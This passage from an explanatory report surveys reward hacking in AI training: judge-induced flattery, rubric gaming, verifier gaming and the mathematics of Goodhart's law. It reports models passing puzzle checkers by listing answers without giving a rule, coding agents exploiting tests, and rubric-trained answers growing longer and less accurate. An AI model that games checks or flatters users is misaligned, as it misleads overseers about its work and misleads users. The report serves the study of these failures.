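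Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge whose instructions favoured one of 20 values or its opposite. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the judge favoured the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. With a neutral judge, it was 37.9%.

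The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant principle can reward flattery, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

#### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, each with a weight. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use,

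reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of unwanted features absent) / total weight

with every weight counted as positive. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for the side effects and 2 for advice on when to see a doctor. A short, accurate answer that omits the last item scores 0.8. A long answer that includes all three and invents a dangerous interaction with another drug scores 1. Adding 10 points for the absence of false claims would reverse the order, to 0.9 and 0.5, but the judge would then have to check the facts itself.

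Reward hacking means raising a score while moving away from the real goal. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish reward hacking caused by a judge that misapplies the rubric from reward hacking caused by a rubric that omits something important. They trained models on medical and scientific questions using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the results with three leading models.

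When the weak judge graded answers to medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, by weight, early in training and 65% by the end. The judge often credited a criterion that asked for two things when the answer met only one. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rubric's flaws remained when a stronger judge applied it during training. The three checkers preferred the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of medical questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. The checkers are also language models and may share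 biases, but the same three models reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric.

Human comparisons still have advantages over rubrics. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people identified the better of two answers more reliably by comparing them than by scoring each against an expert's rubric. However, about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with answer length. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two remedies for problems with rubrics: leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, and checking the rubric for faults before training starts.

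#### Checkable answers

A program can check a mathematics solution by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and it can check code by running tests. Although such a program can be too lenient, *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that it is inexpensive to run, gives the same score every time and isn't affected by flattery.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. The checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Some models passed by listing the direction of each train, without giving a rule that would apply to new trains. Models trained on checkable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, did this, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained that way, did not. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites similar behaviour in coding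 agents, which often exploit the tests when the task is impossible.

Researchers disagree about how much the training itself causes models to cheat. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two views. One is that training is robust to a checker's mistakes, and models that cheat already had the habit. The other is that training amplifies even a trace of cheating. The kind of mistake may explain part of the disagreement, since random errors give a model nothing consistent to exploit, but a model can learn a shortcut that the checker always accepts.

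*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) supports the second view for lenient checkers. The researchers built tasks whose correct reward they could calculate exactly, then trained small models with deliberately weakened checkers. In every repeat of the main experiment, models trained with the lenient checker earned less true reward than models trained with an exact checker.

### How developers combine the targets in 2026

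Checkable rewards have become the main way to improve models' reasoning, according to Helff and colleagues, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* credits them with the recent progress of reasoning models. But they have not replaced human judgements. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers still need reward models for open-ended helpfulness, because a program mostly can't check it. Mahmoud and colleagues describe rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects such as medicine, where an answer has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe.

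One model can go through several of these stages. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) examines the OLMo 3 family, which includes versions trained on preferences and versions trained on checkable rewards. The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

Developers also combine targets within a single stage. If a user asks for a summary in exactly three bullet points, a program can count the bullet points but can't check whether they summarise the text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking* reports that some developers therefore add a preference-based reward model, or a language model that checks whether the answer does what the user meant. The assistant can then no longer score well by writing just any three bullet points, but the extra check takes more computing,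 and the assistant can again learn to write what a model scores highly rather than what the user meant.

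## What happens when a stand-in is optimised: general results

Most of the stand-ins in the earlier sections were correlated with the goal. Sicker patients do cost more, and people do click on useful pages. But a ranking system acts on the few patients or pages at the top, and a proxy can be wrong about those few even when it correlates well with the goal across the whole set.

### Selecting on a noisy measurement

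Suppose each page has a true value Y*, and the proxy adds a random error to it:

Y = Y* + error

If the values and errors are independent and both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with an average of zero, the expected true value of a page with score Y is

E[Y* | Y] = Y × Var(Y*) / (Var(Y*) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula as the simplest account of what happens when a system optimises an imperfect reward. With equal variances the fraction is one half. A page that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, because pages with such high scores are usually both good and lucky.

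If both standard deviations are 1, the top-scoring page out of 10 has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the top-scoring page out of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The page with the highest true value in the thousand, which nobody can identify, averages 3.2. The top pages' scores are higher than their true values, but sorting by score is still the right policy, and selecting from more pages gives a better top page on average.

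### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are harmless here because very large ones are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the proxy is exactly right for 999 pages in 1,000, but a bug adds 10 points to the remaining page's score, whatever its quality. The correlation between proxy and true value rises from 0.71 to 0.95.

| Share of pages selected | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.74 |
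| Top 1% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.75 |

One in ten pages in the top 1% is there because of the bug, as is every page in the top 0.1%, so selecting the top 0.1% is no better than picking pages at random. An even stricter cutoff picks the best of the overrated pages, and the true value of the selection recovers.

It recovers because every error has the same size. With a heavy-tailed error, there is always a larger one to find. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, as with financial returns. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, and the two are independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the expected true value of the selected items then falls back to the population average as the selection threshold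 rises. A huge score is almost always due to a huge error, not to a good item with a moderate error.

They also show that the KL penalty described in the section on chat assistants can't prevent this. Suppose the starting model produces an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Training could produce an assistant that gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 in 1% of conversations and behaves as before in the rest. Its average reward rises by at least 10, at a KL of only about 0.15. If it instead gives an answer with a reward above a million in one of every 100,000 conversations, the average still rises by at least 10, and the KL is about 0.0003. For comparison, choosing the best of 16 drafts has a KL of about 1.8. In both cases the average reward looks excellent and the penalty is tiny, but nearly all the answers are the same as before.

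Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models for heavy tails and found rewards consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme rewards. If an assistant had used the highest-reward text they found as its reply in 1% of conversations, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL of about 13. This is fairly good evidence that the catastrophic case did not apply to those models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

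Independence is a more doubtful assumption than light tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an example in which items with lower true values tend to have larger errors, as would happen if the emptiest articles had the most misleading headlines. The error has a heavy tail, and as selection gets stricter, the expected true value falls to its minimum, well below the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation is useless and strong if it is harmful.

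### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

These names refer to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to control something. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither explains why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

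- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy also selects for error, so the top-scoring page of a thousand is partly lucky.
- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Causal:** someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them more.
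- **Adversarial:** people with other aims respond to the proxy, as publishers did to Facebook's points, or as people supposedly did in colonial India when they bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but by itself, with normally distributed errors, it only makes gains smaller than they look. The other three can turn gains into losses, and they are harder to detect in advance because data from before the optimisation may include no extreme values and no attempts to exploit the measure.

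### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also measure one part of the goal perfectly and ignore the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this case mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

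Their own example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. A version with only engagement quality and well-being works the same way. Suppose neither can fall below zero and the system starts with high well-being.

| Engagement (the proxy) | Well-being | Total value |
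|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first, optimising engagement helps, because a large gain in engagement reduces well-being only slightly. Once the two are equal, each further gain in engagement is smaller than the resulting loss of well-being. The system continues because its proxy doesn't include well-being, and the total ends up lower than it started. A company that stopped its experiment at an engagement of 6 would see both the proxy and the total value rise.

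Under the general theorem, the total eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the world either impossible or bad. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given value form a compact set.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

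The damage depends mainly on two conditions, both of them necessary: the omitted attribute can fall very low, and the trade-offs get steadily worse. Leaving an attribute out of the proxy isn't enough on its own. If well-being could not fall below 5, engagement would stop at 8.7 and the total at 13.7, which is still better than the start. If each extra unit of engagement reduced well-being by exactly one unit, the total would stay at 11.8 however far the system went.

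Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the machine must keep the omitted attributes at their current levels. If it started with unused capacity, at an engagement of 2 and well-being of 8, it could raise engagement to 6 and the total from 10 to 14. If it started from the first row of the table, it could do nothing, because all the capacity is in use. The machine also has to identify the omitted attributes, which is hard when nobody has listed them.

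In the second remedy, people regularly replace the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources those attributes use. In the example, they would switch from engagement to well-being, or stop, at about 7.1. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. People must also know how much they would value a little more well-being, even though they may have left it out of the original proxy because they could not measure it. In the model, the two remedies together lead to the best possible state.

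### Measured curves

Using human judges to test how far a proxy can be optimised would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised answers against the small models and recorded the scores from both the small and large models.

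The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. When the system chose the best of N drafts, the true score followed

true score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Illustrative values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 give a peak of 0.80 at about 150 drafts and a fall to 0.53 at 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted what happened at up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

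Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the fall in the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger assistant did not over-optimise more than a small one, and a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, because the optimised answers were unlike those in the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

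These experiments use another model as the "truth", so the curves show how a copy of that model diverges from it. They don't measure any difference between what human raters choose and what is good for them, which was the main problem with flattery.

More recent work relates the peak to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support. Ignoring constants, it is

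best improvement ≈ √min(log M, K)

where K is the largest KL that the developer allows. They tested the part about data using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth, smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but fitted significantly worse for the larger models when the labels had no added noise.

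The returns to data are therefore very low. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 40% under the formula. The formula also suggests increasing the amount of optimisation, K, in step with log M. For a system that picks the best of N drafts, ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many drafts. Aouad and colleagues tested this only by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed model. They have not tested it on human preferences or on an assistant trained against the reward.

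The true score often rises and then falls, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work showing that it can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which choosing among more drafts must eventually lower the true score, and proposes a hedging method to find the best number of drafts. In its experiments, this method did significantly better than ordinary best-of-N.

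### Predictions that change what they predict

The calculations so far assume that the items' true values stay the same while the system selects among them. But often the system's predictions change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. Their example is a bank that predicts an applicant may default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

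Suppose a bank has a risky group of applicants and a safe group of the same size. If it predicted 50% for everyone, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group would default. Each percentage point added to a prediction raises the actual default rate by 0.2 points, and each point subtracted lowers it by 0.2. The bank trains a model on its past loans and predicts 70% for the risky group. The higher interest rates push actual defaults to 74%. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%.

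This is a stable point, meaning that retraining on the data the model has produced gives the same model again. If θ is how far the prediction lies from 50%, μ is how far the default rate would lie from 50% if the bank predicted 50% for everyone, and ε is the strength of the influence, then

stable θ = μ / (1 − ε)

Here μ and ε are both 0.2, so θ is 0.25. A bank that tests its predictions at this point will find them exactly right on average, although its own interest rates caused some of the defaults.

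A stable model doesn't have the lowest error a model could achieve. That minimum is at

best θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

or 0.33. The bank would predict 83% for the risky group, and 77% would default. Its predictions would be too high, but its average squared error would fall from 0.188 to 0.183, because outcomes are easier to predict when the two groups differ more. "Best" refers only to the bank's loss function. More of the risky applicants would default.

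Retraining doesn't always settle down. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), it is certain to converge to a single stable point if the loss is smooth, has a clear minimum and

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If any of these assumptions fails, convergence is not guaranteed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining does converge, but to the stable point with the highest possible error on the data the model produces.

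This theory also covers cases where people deliberately adapt to a model. For example, if people write posts to score well under a feed's formula and the feed learns from those posts, it may reach a stable point where it predicts replies accurately but most users would prefer the posts it used to show.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Some proxies are safe at any level of optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a reward model scoring every answer exactly 3 points too high still puts the answers in the right order.

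If the true value and the error are jointly normal, stricter selection keeps raising the expected true value as long as the proxy and the true value are positively correlated, even when the error depends on the value. A correlation of only 0.3 is then enough at any level of selection, whereas the buggy proxy, with a correlation of 0.95, is useless in the top 0.1%. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimisation generally remains useful if the true value has a heavier tail than the error. This could apply where a few items are far more valuable than the rest.

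A weak correlation between the stand-in and the true value among the selected items doesn't prove failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that in the normal case this correlation shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, while the true value keeps rising, a pattern they call benign.

It might seem enough for the proxy to be unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero for items of every true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. True values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for items between −1 and 1, where it has a large random error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling items, so with very strict selection the expected true value can't rise above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out as 1, because the better middling items need less luck to reach a high score.)

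The correlation between a proxy and a goal also depends on the behaviour that produced the data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of traffic control, where the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a system trained to raise average speed produced worse commutes than typical human driving. The paper calls it reward hacking when a proxy correlates with the goal under the original behaviour, but optimising the proxy achieves the goal less well than that behaviour did.

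Proxies are safer when the recorded behaviour already takes account of the goal, as applications probably did in the French job experiments. They are also safer when optimisation is limited. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. In their model, limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. They note that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign.

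Developers seldom know in advance how the errors are distributed, but they can check the true value of the items the system selects. In the bug example, a random sample of 1,000 pages would contain about one overrated page, which a team could easily dismiss as an oddity. If the team instead checked 20 pages from the top 0.1%, all 20 would be overrated. Developers have to repeat the check whenever the system becomes more selective or people adapt to it, because different pages will then reach the top.
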